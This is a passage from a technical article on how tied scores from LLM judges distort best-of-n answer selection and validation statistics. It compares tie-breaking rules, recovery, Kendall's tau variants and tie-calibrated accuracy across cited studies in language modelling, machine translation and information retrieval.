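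This makes the identity of the main judge puzzling, because Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5. If GPT-5 produced both sets of scores, it tied 16% of pairs in one and 67% in the other, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.47. Its successor GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the same labels. In a separate pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 scored answers one at a time and recovered 79.8%. Landesberg also reports running the judge at a temperature of 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan found GPT-5 didn't offer.

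The simplest explanation is that the main scores came from a weaker judge, perhaps GPT-4.1-nano, though very different settings for GPT-5 might also explain them. Either way, the 21.0% is better read as the result of a weak judge that gives many tied scores than as a measure of GPT-5's ability. The same doubt applies to any comparison between these scores and GPT-5's verdicts in another format.

Recovery can also be low with other labels. On 512 mathematics problems with four answers each, Landesberg used known correctness as the reference and found a recovery of about 32%, with 37% of pairs tied. Recovery was higher, at 87%, on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, where 19% of pairs were tied.

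The reported 99% rate of top ties also needs checking. A tie rate of 67% means that about four of the six pairs per prompt tie on average. This can happen even if the top score is tied on almost every prompt. For example, all four answers could tie on a third of prompts, and three could tie above a single worse answer on the rest. The judge would then often identify a worst answer but almost never a best one, which could happen if its scores crowd near the top of the scale.

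Landesberg also reports an accuracy of 48.4% on a 500-prompt subsample with the same 99% rate of top ties, which is harder to reconcile. A random pick from two or more tied answers finds a unique best answer at most half the time. To reach 48.4%, nearly every prompt would need exactly two answers tied for first, with the best answer almost always one of them. At most a third of pairs could then tie, about half the rate in the full data. Perhaps this accuracy measures something else, such as how often the pick is any of several equally good answers. The 21.0% recovery holds either way, because it is based on the quality of the selected answers.

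### Ties or weak discrimination?

The main judge missed 79% of the possible gain. Some of that loss came from ties, and some came from scoring worse answers above better ones. Landesberg offers a simple model for separating the two. Let an answer's quality O follow a standard normal distribution, and let its score be

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²)Z,

where Z is independent noise from the same distribution and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. Such scores never tie. An answer with score S has an expected quality of ρS, and the highest score is on average as large as the highest quality. The expected quality of the selected answer is therefore ρ times that of the best answer, so recovery equals ρ.

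Without ties, the judge's correlation of 0.27 would thus give a recovery of 27%, 6 points more than it achieved. This difference underestimates how much ties reduce recovery, because Landesberg calculated the correlation from scores that already had ties, and ties usually lower the correlation.

A higher estimate assumes that finer scores would let the judge order tied pairs as accurately as the pairs it did separate, 67.6% of which it ordered correctly. In the same model, the share of pairs a judge orders correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 67.6% corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.53 and a recovery of about 53%. Ties would then account for 32 of the 79 missing points. This estimate is probably too high for pointwise scoring, because tied answers are likely to be closer in quality than answers the judge separated.

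By these estimates, weak discrimination caused more than half of the loss. The split is rough, since real qualities aren't normally distributed and Landesberg's table of requirements would give a larger loss from ties. The split also doesn't show everything the model can distinguish, because a judge may detect differences between two answers side by side that it misses when it scores each alone.

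A simulation by Landesberg also suggests that the number of levels matters less than the judge's accuracy. With the noise held constant, recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 levels, 51.1% for 10 levels and 40.8% for 5 levels. Landesberg concludes that 20 levels are a meaningful bottleneck, but using them instead of continuous scores lowered recovery by less than 3 points, while the noise lowered it by over 42. The main judge's scores were so concentrated that it had only about 1.5 effective levels, so ties could have lowered its recovery by much more than 3 points.

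When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on the 500-prompt subsample, ties for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

The best evidence that ties hurt selection is the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two judges were about equally accurate on the pairs to which they gave different scores, but GPT-5.2 did so for 75% of pairs and Claude for only 40%. GPT-5.2 recovered 22 points more. It may also have had an advantage because GPT-5, a closely related model, appears to have written the reference labels.

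### Ten answers rated from 1 to 5

Ties can distort selection more when a judge must choose among ten answers on a five-point scale. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests whether judges help models give better answers. In its best-of-n selection task, a model answers each question once by always taking the most likely token (the greedy answer) and nine more times by sampling. The questions come from eight datasets covering mathematics, programming and instruction following. The judges are open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained for grading.

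Zhou and colleagues kept all the answers tied for the top rating and calculated the worst, average and best result a developer could get by choosing among them. If three answers tie and two are correct, these results are 0, 2/3 and 1. Many judges gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient consistently rated all ten equally high.

Zhou and colleagues chart a very large gap between the worst and best results, without giving exact figures. They write that random tie-breaking can move performance "from extremely poor to near oracle", where the oracle always picks the best answer. That describes a single question better than a whole benchmark, where good and bad luck mostly cancel out. On GSM8K's 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, the standard deviation in overall accuracy from random tie-breaking would be at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy would reach either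 end of the range only if the tie-breaking rule consistently picked wrong answers or consistently picked right ones.

A judge can have a high best-case result even if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If it gives all ten answers a 5, its best case is perfect because the best answer is always in the tied group, but its average result is the same as picking at random. The average is therefore the fair measure of a judge when ties are broken at random.

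Zhou and colleagues compared these ratings with a round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair of answers and the answer with the most points wins. The next table shows the results for SFR-Judge-70B, a judge trained for grading, when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers. BigCodeBench and MBPP+ contain programming tasks, and AlpacaEval tests instruction following. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

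| Dataset | Random pick | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Round-robin | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.0 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 56.8 |
| MBPP+ | 55.2 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 76.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 26.8 | 29.4 | 40.5 | 55.1 |

On AlpacaEval, the ratings recovered 9% of the possible gain and the round-robin 49%. On GSM8K, the figures were 44% and 81%. On MBPP+, however, the ratings recovered 26% and the round-robin only 8%. Across all judges and models, the round-robin usually did better on each dataset except MBPP+. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the judge compared each pair in both orders, so the round-robin required 90 verdicts per question instead of 10 ratings.

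Scoring answers one at a time isn't always this weak. The reward model Skywork-Reward-27B also scores each answer alone, and its picks reached 39.0 on AlpacaEval, close to the round-robin's score, and 90.4 on GSM8K. Finer scores may explain part of its advantage over the 1–5 ratings, but its different training may too.

Reducing ties didn't reliably improve the choice. When Zhou and colleagues told judges to award one point for each of five requirements, the Prometheus judges gave fewer top ratings than the other judges, but their picks were no better on average. With the same Llama model writing the answers, the smaller Prometheus judge's picks scored 83.3% on GSM8K with this prompt, compared with 84.3% under the plain 1–5 instructions and 82.1% for a random pick.

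A judge is worth using only if its picks beat the greedy answer, which the developer could use without a judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on BigCodeBench, the greedy answer was correct 31.7% of the time. All six specialised judges that gave plain 1–5 ratings beat the random pick's 28.0%, but four of them did worse than the greedy answer. With those four, the developer would have got worse code despite generating nine more answers and collecting ten ratings.

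## Which answers do tie-breaking rules favour?

Every best-of-n implementation has a tie-breaking rule, even if its developer didn't choose one. If the tied answers differ in length, origin or position in a file, the rule may favour the same type of answer whenever there is a tie.

In the blue-sky example, suppose A has 90 words, B has 60, C has 80 and D has 110, and the file lists them in the order D, B, C, A. The table shows which answer each rule picks and the quality of that answer.

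| Rule | 1–5 ratings (A, B and C tie) | Accept or reject (all four tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.76 on average | 0.74 on average |
| First in the list | B, 0.70 | D, 0.68 |
| Shortest | B, 0.70 | B, 0.70 |
| Longest | A, 0.90 | D, 0.68 |
| Pairwise comparison by the judge | A, 0.90 | A, 0.90 |
| Rubric total as a secondary score | A, 0.90 | A, 0.90 |

The longest-answer rule picks the best answer in one column and the worst in the other, because both A's comparison and D's rambling add words. The last two rules succeed only because the judge's other verdicts happen to be right about A in this example.

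### The first answer in the list

A developer might select the best answer with this line of Python:

```python
best = answers[scores.index(max(scores))]
```

The `index` function returns the first position where the highest score occurs. If the judge accepts all four answers, the scores are [1, 1, 1, 1] and the code returns D, the first in the list, however good the other three are. The developer has generated and judged four answers, but the selection is equivalent to best-of-one. The code raises no error, and running it again on the same file gives the same result.

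When a judge is lenient, the tie-breaking rule can determine the winner on most prompts. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) had judges pick among sampled answers to questions about cause and effect. A judge with 12 billion parameters gave its maximum score to 78% of the answers. If ties go to the earliest answer, as in the study's main comparison, the first answer wins whenever it gets the maximum score, which is about 78% of the time. The judge's picks were correct on 6.0% of questions, compared with 7.2% for always keeping the first answer. At least one sampled answer was correct on 23.1% of questions.

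If one model writes all the answers with the same settings, their order is unrelated to quality, so the first tied answer is on average as good as a random one. Picking the first tied answer causes bias when the order depends on the answers' length or how they were generated. Some scripts request answers in parallel and store them as they arrive, so the first is often the shortest. Others put the greedy answer first. In Zhou and colleagues' test on BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer beat a random pick by almost four points. With that answer listed first, a judge that gave all ten answers the same score would appear to beat random selection by the same amount.

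List order can also make two judges seem to agree. If both give all four answers to a prompt the same score, they pick the same answer every time under the first-in-list rule, but only 25% of the time under independent random draws. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes this effect in a study of automated driving, where many video frames tied at a value of zero. Breaking the ties by row order made two independent systems select the same early frames.

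The tie-breaking rule sometimes hardly matters. Vaidya and colleagues also built a symbolic checker that scores answers from 0 to 6 and keeps the earliest with the highest score. When they recalculated its accuracy with every tie going to the worst tied answer, it fell by at most 0.6 points for seven of the eight models that wrote the answers, and by 4.3 points for the other. The checker tests almost the same property that determines whether an answer is correct, so its top-scoring answers are usually all right or all wrong. If a judge gives most answers its maximum score, its top-scoring answers may be a mix of right and wrong.

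Two other studies tested whether their conclusions held under different tie-breaking rules. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a reward model kept its lead in completeness over two rivals when ties were broken at random instead of by the original order. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined majority votes on multiple-choice questions about videos, where ties occurred on about 4% of questions in one benchmark and 6% in another. The direction of its main result stayed the same whether ties went to the first answer to appear, the alphabetically first or the alphabetically last.

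### Shorter or longer answers

Length can help identify correct answers on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a selector that always picked the answer with the shortest reasoning out of 32. On prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, it was right 87% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, compared with 75% for majority vote. On GSM8K, it was right only 70% of the time. Wrong answers to Countdown tend to be long because the model tries one idea after another. The selector used only length, so these figures don't show how well length would separate answers that a judge had tied.

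Landesberg tested how using answer length to calibrate a judge's scores affects selection. Calibration adjusts scores to match reference labels more closely. Calibration that uses only the score leaves tied answers tied, and it lowered recovery by just 0.3 points on average across the five judges compared earlier. When calibration also used answer length, tied answers could get different scores. Recovery then rose by 2.6 points on average, but directional agreement fell by 3.7 points. Directional agreement is the share of pairs ordered correctly, excluding pairs tied by the judge or by the reference labels.

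A tie-breaking rule can raise recovery while lowering directional agreement, because directional agreement counts only the pairs that aren't tied, whereas recovery counts every prompt and settles any remaining ties at random. Suppose there are 100 prompts with two answers each, and one answer is better by the same amount on every prompt. The judge separates 40 pairs and orders 30 of them correctly, so directional agreement is 75%. A random draw picks the better answer in 30 of the 60 tied pairs, which makes 60 good picks in total and a recovery of 20%. If length breaks all the ties instead and gets 33 right, there are 63 good picks and recovery rises to 26%. Directional agreement falls to 63%, because it now includes all 100 pairs.

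The gain suggests that length was slightly informative about quality among the tied answers. If breaking ties by length had been right in only 30 of the 60 ties, recovery would have stayed at 20%, because a random draw does equally well. Landesberg says that length improves recovery "mechanically" by breaking ties, even though the tie-breaks don't follow quality, but this can't be the whole explanation. The gain could also be partly chance, since the test used only about 500 prompts, or come from length reordering answers that the judge had already scored differently.

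### A second judge call or a secondary score

Asking the judge to compare the tied answers directly can provide new information. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers per question and check the promising ones 50 times each. An answer's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three scored within 5 percentage points of one another but reached different results, the model compared each pair 100 times, looking for the point where the two solutions diverged. The answer that won the most comparisons became the final answer.

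| Correct answers | Majority vote | Highest score, no tie-break | Highest score, with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, the judge did worse than a majority vote until it compared the leading answers directly. The top three answers scored nearly 90% on average, so the original checks did little to separate them. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may account for some of the gain. Direct comparison also introduces position bias, and comparing three answers takes 300 extra calls.

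A secondary score can break ties by reusing verdicts the judge has already given. *Mid-Harness* (2026) selects the next action for an AI agent working in a computer terminal. The judge first compares neighbouring candidates arranged in a ring, then compares candidates with the leaders from that round. If the final scores tie, the candidate with the higher score from the ring round wins. Those scores can tie too, so the system also gives each candidate a random priority from a recorded seed.

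### When evaluators put the right answer first

Ties misled researchers in other fields long before automated judges existed. A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as "Paris, capital of, France". To test whether a model can fill in a missing entity, researchers have it score every possible entity and check where the correct one ranks. A common measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by that rank, so a model that always puts the correct entity first gets 1.

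*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that some neural networks gave many entities exactly the same score. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates tied with the correct one. Most of the networks' internal values were zero, which erased the differences between candidates. The evaluation code ranked the correct candidate above any that tied with it, so a model that gave everything the same score would have got a perfect result.

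Sun and colleagues re-evaluated the models with the correct candidate placed first, at random or last among those tied with it. One model, CapsE, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.511, 0.150 and 0.134 respectively. ConvE, an older model with almost no ties, scored 0.324 whether the correct candidate came first or last. CapsE seemed far better than ConvE when the correct candidate came first, but scored less than half as much as ConvE with random placement. Sun and colleagues recommended random placement, which *MLMLM* (2020) then adopted.

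The same mistake can still occur in recommender systems. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, tested a simple score on 30,000 lists of beauty products, each with one relevant product stored first and 30 others after it. Sorting kept tied products in their stored order, which put the relevant product ahead of any it tied with. The score's ranking quality was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell to 0.17 when a rule unrelated to storage order broke the ties.

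Search engine evaluation had a less obvious version of the problem. Cabanac, Hubert and colleagues (2010), in *Tie-Breaking Bias*, studied trec_eval, a standard evaluation program that orders tied documents by their identifiers. *Tie-breaking Bias in IR*, a web page by the French research institute IRIT, illustrates the effect with two researchers, Alice and Bob, who each retrieve an irrelevant document and a relevant one with equal scores. The program moves Alice's relevant document to first place because its identifier is WSJ5, but leaves Bob's, AP8, in second, so Alice's result is twice as good. When Bob modifies his system and it happens to retrieve WSJ4 instead of AP8, his result improves only because of the identifier.

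### Averaging over every order

Random tie-breaking removes these advantages, but the result varies from run to run. McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, found that the arbitrary order chosen for tied documents could change which of several scoring functions looked best. They proposed averaging over all possible orders of the tied documents. Listing the orders is impractical because ten tied documents have over 3.6 million. They therefore derived formulas that give the same averages for six common measures without listing the orders.

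Suppose an evaluator counts the relevant documents in the top k, and the cut-off falls inside a group of m tied documents, r of which are relevant. If s of the top k places are left for this group, it contributes s × r/m relevant documents on average. For example, if 12 documents are tied for 3 places and 4 of them are relevant, the average is 3 × 4/12 = 1.

Best-of-n selection picks one answer, so the expected quality under random tie-breaking for a prompt is exactly the average quality of the tied answers, the same average used earlier to measure the cost of ties. Averaging this over all prompts gives the expected overall result without a random seed. The worst and best cases, which Zhou and colleagues reported for JETTS, can be included as bounds.

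*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the expected success rate at any n, when the answers are independent samples and ties are broken at random:

P(n) = Σ_b (R_bⁿ − R_{b−1}ⁿ) c_b,

where R_b is the share of answers that score b or lower and c_b is the share of answers scoring exactly b that are correct. The term in brackets is the probability that b is the highest score among the n answers. For example, suppose a judge accepts 40% of answers, of which 70% are correct, and 30% of the answers it rejects are correct. A single answer is correct 46% of the time, the pick from four answers 65%, and the pick from 16 answers almost 70%. More answers can't raise the success rate above 70% unless the tie-breaking rule itself can tell right from wrong.

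When the exact average is hard to calculate, an evaluator can estimate it by repeating the random draws and averaging the results. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) resolved ties with 100 recorded seeds and reported the average. In Guo and colleagues' test, the average over 100 seeds was 0.1694, and the exact value was 0.1693.

A deployed system still has to return one answer. Recording the seed lets a developer reproduce the choice, but usually only if the code receives the same answers in the same order. Guo and colleagues avoid this dependence by calculating a pseudo-random number for each item from a published seed and fixed identifiers. For best-of-n selection, a developer could calculate the number from the seed, the prompt and the answer's text.

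### When cost or brevity should decide

Answers that get the same score from a judge may still differ in quality. In the blue-sky example, the shortest answer tied at 4 out of 5 is worse than a random pick, because it leaves out the comparison. When two answers are equally good, a developer may reasonably prefer the shorter one because it is quicker to read. Likewise, if two programs pass all the tests, it is sensible to choose the one that uses fewer computing resources.

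A developer can check for such a loss on a sample with reference labels, by comparing the quality of the rule's picks with the exact average for random tie-breaking. If the picks are worse, the developer can decide whether the saving from shorter answers justifies the loss in quality. The check should cover every pair of scores that the system treats as tied, since a rule that also applies to near-ties can override real differences in quality.

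Keeping the first of the tied answers can also save computation. If the judge's maximum score is known and the answers come in random order, a system can generate them one at a time and stop at the first that gets the maximum. It returns the same answer that the first-in-list rule would choose after generating all n. If each answer independently has a 78% chance of getting the maximum, the system generates about 1.3 answers per prompt on average instead of 8.

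## Which validation statistics hide ties?

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with reference labels and summarising the agreement in one number. That number can be high even if most answers to the same prompt have tied scores. Whether ties lower it depends on which answers the statistic compares and how it counts a tie.

### Prompt averages and deviations

Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have qualities of 0.92 and 0.88, and two answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.42 and 0.38. A judge gives both easy answers a 90 and both hard answers a 40. Its scores correlate with quality at more than 0.99 over the four answers, yet they don't show which answer to either prompt is better.

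Landesberg analyses this problem by splitting each score into the average score for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Best-of-n selection depends only on the deviations, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which one is highest. The global correlation, calculated over all answers to all prompts, mixes the two parts. If every prompt has the same number of answers,

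r_global = r_between × √(b_J b_R) + r_within × √(w_J w_R),

where r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages and r_within the correlation between the deviations. The terms b_J and b_R are the shares of variance between prompts for the judge and the reference labels, and w_J and w_R are the remaining shares, within prompts.

The judge that recovered 21% of the possible gain had a global correlation of 0.47 but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. These figures give an r_between of about 0.53, so the formula's between-prompt term is about 0.41 and its within-prompt term about 0.06. The judge's ability to order answers to the same prompt contributed only about an eighth of the global correlation. With the same variance shares, a judge whose within-prompt deviations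 were noise would still have a global correlation of 0.41, and one whose within-prompt deviations matched the labels perfectly would reach only 0.63.

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) tested an extreme case from machine translation, using two deliberately limited metrics that predict a translation's quality without using the translation itself. One uses only the source text and the other only a human translation of it, so each gives every translation of the same text an identical score. On English–German data, their global correlations with expert ratings were 0.26 and 0.25, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, a long-established metric that compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation. Predicting which texts are hard to translate was apparently enough to beat BLEU.

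DiIanni and Deutsch propose a statistic that removes this advantage. For every pair of translations of the same text, they compute two differences, one between the metric's scores and one between the human scores, then correlate the two sets of differences. Both limited metrics get exactly 0. If every prompt has the same number of answers, this statistic equals Landesberg's within-prompt correlation.

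A developer can also raise the global correlation without improving selection. Landesberg's score-only calibration raised the five judges' global correlations by about 23% on average but slightly lowered recovery.

A scoring format can also have a lower global correlation and still pick the best answer more often. In the five-format study by Gondara and colleagues, DeepSeek's tournament scores had a global rank correlation of 0.28 with the reference scores, compared with 0.64 for its accept-or-reject verdicts. But the tournament picked a best answer on 54% of prompts, and the accept-or-reject verdicts did so on 51%. Tournament scores compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer can get a high score by beating worse ones. This lowers the global correlation but doesn't affect selection.

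### Easy pairs in the test set

The choice of candidate answers can inflate a judge's validation statistics just as much. When Landesberg added the unhelpful answers mentioned earlier, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of untied pairs ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, even though the judge's scores for the original answers hadn't changed. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that included an unhelpful answer, and these percentages imply that such pairs made up about two thirds of all untied pairs.

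Separating out the prompt averages doesn't solve this problem, because the gap between a good answer and a terrible one to the same prompt remains. The test set needs answers as similar to one another as those the judge will choose between in use.

Global correlation can still help compare judges that scored the same answers. It was 0.87 for GPT-5.2, 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.56 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.47 for Gemini-2.5-flash and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, and ranking the judges by recovery gives the same order. The within-prompt correlation was higher for GPT-4.1-mini than for Claude, although Claude recovered slightly more. With only five judges and about 500 prompts, these differences in ranking may be due to chance. Treating a particular level of global correlation as good enough for selection is riskier. In Landesberg's 24-prompt pilot, the global correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered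 only 2.2% of the possible gain.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, pair by pair. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, and E the number they put in opposite orders. T_J pairs tie only in the judge's scores, T_R only in the reference, and T_B in both. Two common versions of tau, and a related measure called Somers' D, differ only in the denominator:

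τ_a = (C − E) / (C + E + T_J + T_R + T_B)

τ_b = (C − E) / √((C + E + T_J)(C + E + T_R))

Somers' D = (C − E) / (C + E + T_J)

This version of Somers' D leaves out pairs that tie in the reference, where neither choice is wrong.

Gondara and colleagues give an example in which the reference ranks answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two pairs correctly (a with c, b with c) and ties a with b. Tau-a and Somers' D are both 2/3, or about 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Yet a random draw between the accepted answers picks a only half the time.

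Breaking a tie at random orders the pair correctly half the time, so on average the pair adds nothing to C − E. Tau-a and Somers' D treat ties the same way, counting the tied pair in the denominator but not in the numerator. Tau-b shrinks the denominator when the judge ties, so it penalizes the tie less.

None of the three statistics, including tau-a, distinguishes a tie for first place from a tie among lower-ranked answers. If the judge accepted only a, it would again order two pairs correctly and tie one, so all three statistics would stay the same, but it would now pick a every time. A check for best-of-n selection should therefore also measure how often the judge picks the best answer.

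With real judges, tau-b can reverse the order of the formats. The table shows Gondara and colleagues' results for DeepSeek, averaged over prompts. The last column is the share of prompts on which the pick had the highest reference score. A random pick would have the highest score on 35.7% of prompts.

| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Somers' D | Picked a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 50.5% |
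| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.406 | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 0.457 | 60.7% |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 0.401 | 0.315 | 0.369 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 0.336 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 54.4% |

Accept-or-reject ranked first among the formats by tau-b for DeepSeek and Nemotron, and second for Qwen. But it ranked last for DeepSeek and Qwen both by tau-a and by how often the judge picked a best answer. For Nemotron, it ranked third on both measures, ahead of the two comparative formats, whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers.

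The smaller denominator probably explains only part of the gap. No prompt in the study had more than four answers, and with four or fewer, tau-b can be at most twice tau-a, yet DeepSeek's average tau-b for accept-or-reject was 2.5 times its average tau-a. The tau-b average likely also leaves out prompts where the judge gave every answer the same verdict, since tau-b is then zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. Those are exactly the prompts on which the judge was no help.

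Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed how to exploit this gap. They sorted a translation metric's finely graded scores into a few equal-width buckets. Its average tau-b rose substantially because all the translations of some difficult texts now tied, and those texts dropped out of the average. The problem had also affected a real ranking. The metric MaTESe had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X, 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296.

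### Wrong, right or half right

Many benchmarks for judges report accuracy on pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Strict accuracy counts a tie as wrong, lenient accuracy counts it as right, and tie-aware accuracy counts it as half right. A fourth version leaves out tied pairs.

Girrbach and colleagues report strict and lenient agreement with GPT-4's preferences for the 12 judges described earlier. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B had 50.1% strict agreement and 92.6% lenient agreement, so it ordered 50.1% of pairs correctly, tied 42.5% and got 7.4% wrong. The two middle columns below are calculated from the same two measures.

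| Judge and scale | Strict | Tie-aware | Without ties | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50% | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61% | 75% | 84% | 88% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 17% | 51% | 55% | 86% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34% | 51% | 52% | 68% |

InternLM's lenient agreement is 86%, but choosing by its scores and breaking ties at random would match GPT-4's preference only 51% of the time. Lenient agreement counts ties as agreement, so a judge that gave every answer a 3 would get 100%.

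Which scale looks better also depends on the statistic. For Llama, the longer scale is better by strict and tie-aware accuracy, but worse by lenient accuracy and when ties are excluded. The longer scale made Llama pick a winner in more pairs, and some of those picks were wrong. Tie-aware accuracy is the relevant statistic for choosing one of two answers, and it improved by about 3 points.

Girrbach and colleagues argue that breaking ties at random makes a judge look better than it is. A judge that orders 40% of pairs correctly, 10% wrongly and ties the rest gets an accuracy of 65%, although it identified the better answer in only 40% of pairs. But a developer using this judge would also end up with the better answer 65% of the time, so 65% is the right figure for predicting the result of selection, as long as the reader knows that 50% is no better than chance. Somers' D equals twice the tie-aware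 accuracy minus one, so it is zero at chance and 0.30 for this judge.

A judge can improve its strict accuracy by adding noise to its scores. Deutsch and colleagues found the same effect with an older version of tau that counted a metric's ties as errors. Breaking ties at random raised the tau of Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-3.5 judge from −0.34 to about 0.15.

### Credit for correct ties

All these versions of accuracy assume that one answer in each pair is better. Deutsch and colleagues worked with data in which this was often false. Experts had marked the errors in each translation, and 53% of English–German pairs had equal scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Tau-a and tau-b give a metric no credit for recognising such pairs as equal. Deutsch and colleagues instead proposed a pairwise accuracy that does:

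accuracy = (C + T_B) / (C + E + T_J + T_R + T_B).

This creates a problem for metrics that output decimals. Metric-X tied on only 0.7% of the English–German pairs, so it could rarely be credited with a correct tie, while Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge tied on 69.6%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It tries the observed score differences as values of ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

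For example, suppose three translations have 0, 0 and 1 errors, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.89 and 0.70. Without calibration, it orders two pairs correctly but misses the tie, so its accuracy is 67%. With ε = 0.05, the first two scores tie and the accuracy is 100%.

Calibration can produce ties that aren't transitive. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and ε = 1, the 1 ties with the 2 and the 2 with the 3, but the 1 doesn't tie with the 3. The best ε depends on the data. For Chinese–English, the value from the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data, perhaps because human ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues choose ε on the test data and argue that this is the fairest way to compare metrics.

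Tie-calibrated accuracy can be very misleading for best-of-n selection. On the English–German data, a metric that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 53.4%, even though it would have zero recovery. The best metric reached only 60.5%. Calibration can also turn a small but correct score difference into a tie, even though a selector using the original scores would have benefited from that difference.

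Failing to recognise ties does little harm when a judge is used to select one of two answers, because either tied answer will do. *FiRE* (2026), a translation benchmark, found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 2.2% of the English–Chinese pairs they had called equally fluent. An accuracy measure that credits correct ties penalises this heavily. That penalty matters when the developer wants to know whether two answers are equally good, but not when the system only has to return one.

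### What followed tie calibration

Tie-calibrated accuracy became an official measure at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used it for single passages in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. To compare whole translation systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether the metric and the human raters separate two systems with similar statistical confidence. On language pairs with a human translation for comparison, GPT-4.1 ranked first at judging systems but 18th at judging passages, and Claude 4 ranked second and 31st.

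Ties may explain much of this drop. A metric that used only the source text, and so tied every translation of a passage, had an accuracy of 19.3%, which implies that the human scores tied on about 19% of pairs. A metric that never tied and ordered the other 81% at random would get about 40% right, but Claude 4 got only 35.2%. Claude 4 is unlikely to have ordered translations worse than chance while ranking systems so well, so it probably tied many pairs that the human raters had separated. Calibration can't fix this because it only adds ties.

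Constant scores thus got 53.4% on the 2022 English–German data and 19.3% in 2025. In 2022, the human scores were error counts, which often tie. In 2025, raters for most languages used a slider from 0 to 100, which allows much finer distinctions. Tie-calibrated accuracy can therefore favor or penalize the same coarse judge, depending on how often the reference labels tie.

Pairwise accuracy also counts a trivial difference in quality as much as a large one, which is partly why DiIanni and Deutsch proposed their statistic. In the 2023 English–German data, tie-calibrated accuracy ranked two further rounds of human ratings fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics, while the new statistic ranked them first and second. Its main drawback is that a single extreme score can change it considerably.

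WMT has not clearly settled on a replacement. On its task page, WMT (2026) promised results for both passages and whole systems but listed the evaluation details as forthcoming. Some practitioners already use several statistics at once. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) compares possible judges by tau-a, rank correlation, how often they pick the best translation, and tie rate. When Gemini-3.5-Flash reasoned before judging, its tau-a rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.1 on a scale with a maximum of 100, but it picked the best translation less often. The team chose the version without reasoning.

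### Matching the statistic to the decision

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| How much does the judge improve best-of-n selection? | Recovery, and how often it picks the best answer |
| How often does it favour the better of two answers? | Tie-aware accuracy or Somers' D |
| How reliable is it when it does separate two answers? | Accuracy without ties, reported with the tie rate |
| Are its ties justified? | Share of its ties that also tie in the reference |
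| Which of two models is better on average? | Agreement with the reference on model averages |
| Which answers to different prompts are worst? | Global correlation |

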